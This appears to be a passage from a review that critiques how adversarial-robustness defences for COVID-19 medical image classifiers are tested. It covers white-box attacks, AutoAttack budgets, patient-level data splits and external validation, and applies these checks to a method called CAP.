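A white-box test should assume that the attacker knows about the defence, so the attack should include every filter, vote and detector. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which tests a defence for everyday photographs, attacks the whole defence, averages over its randomness, and reports the attack that gave the lowest accuracy. The averaging matters for MedRDF because attackers have often broken randomised defences this way, as Dhar and colleagues note.

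**The researchers used several attacks and budgets.** AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, includes one that doesn't need gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that this makes it harder for a defence to look strong just because it hides the gradient. That study tested budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites complaints that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. One of the four attacks uses the third-highest class score, so researchers need to adapt it for two-class tasks such as COVID-19 detection.

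**Robust accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows.** *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for small everyday images under AutoAttack:

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 44.4% | 30.3% | 19.1% | 6.8% |
| R-FGSM | 43.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods use one-step attacks in training and look about equally good at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but R-FGSM fails completely at 12/255. Testing only the smallest budget would not have revealed this failure. If accuracy stays high even at huge budgets, the attack is probably too weak.

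**Patients stayed on one side of the split.** Neither APTOS nor the public Soares files let researchers guarantee this.

A defended network should be tested at another site, and the study should report both clean and robust accuracy there. If it reports only robust accuracy, readers can't tell whether the attack or the change of hospital caused the errors. Mukherjee, Lal, Xu, Almalik and their colleagues all tested their defences on images from the collections used for training. Xiang and colleagues also used images from outside those collections.

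### The checks applied to CAP

CAP passes the first check because it changes only how the network learns. The finished network has no hidden filter or vote, so an attack that uses its weights tests the whole defence. Xiang and colleagues used five attacks, and the three strongest, including AutoAttack, all left accuracy at 85.9%. This suggests that further searching would have found few additional errors.

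The main comparison uses only one budget, 8/255. Xiang and colleagues say that CAP also beat other methods over a range of budgets, but that doesn't show that CAP's accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows.

The patient check is a bigger problem, because almost every patient in the test set probably also had slices in the training set, as with any random split of the Soares files. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 497 slices, of which CAP classified 462 correctly without an attack and 427 under attack. Its lead over FAT under attack was 25 slices, not much more than the 21 that an average patient contributed to the dataset. With a different network design, its lead over the next-best method under AutoAttack was only 7 slices.

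The evidence that the lung outlines caused the gain is also weak. CAP uses one loss function to train the network and another to calculate the attacks. When Xiang and colleagues gave TRADES the same two-loss setup, without the lung outlines, it reached 92.0% clean accuracy and 84.3% under PGD. CAP scored 93.0% and 85.9%, so the rest of the method, including the lung outlines, added only 8 correct slices under attack.

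The outside test used 1,747 attacked images from ten countries, 874 of them positive. (One table lists 4,577 images, but the reported percentages fit four groups that add up to 1,747.) CAP classified about 856 correctly, or 49%. A program that always output "COVID-19" would score 50%, and no attack could change its output. CAP still did better on average than the other methods. The paper doesn't report accuracy on these images without an attack, so the network may have failed on them anyway.

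A change of display setting also reduced CAP's clean accuracy, from 93.3% to 61.2%. Xiang and colleagues trained it to grade severity on MosMedData with the grey scale set for the lungs, then tested it with the grey scale set for soft tissue. The other methods did much worse, but CAP's specificity for CT-1, the most common grade, was only 1.4%. It labelled almost every scan CT-1, which is correct for about 62% of them.

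CAP kept about 86% accuracy against changes of up to eight grey levels, which was better than standard adversarial training, but the test slices probably came from patients who were also in the training data. The results don't show that this protection extends to new patients or other hospitals.
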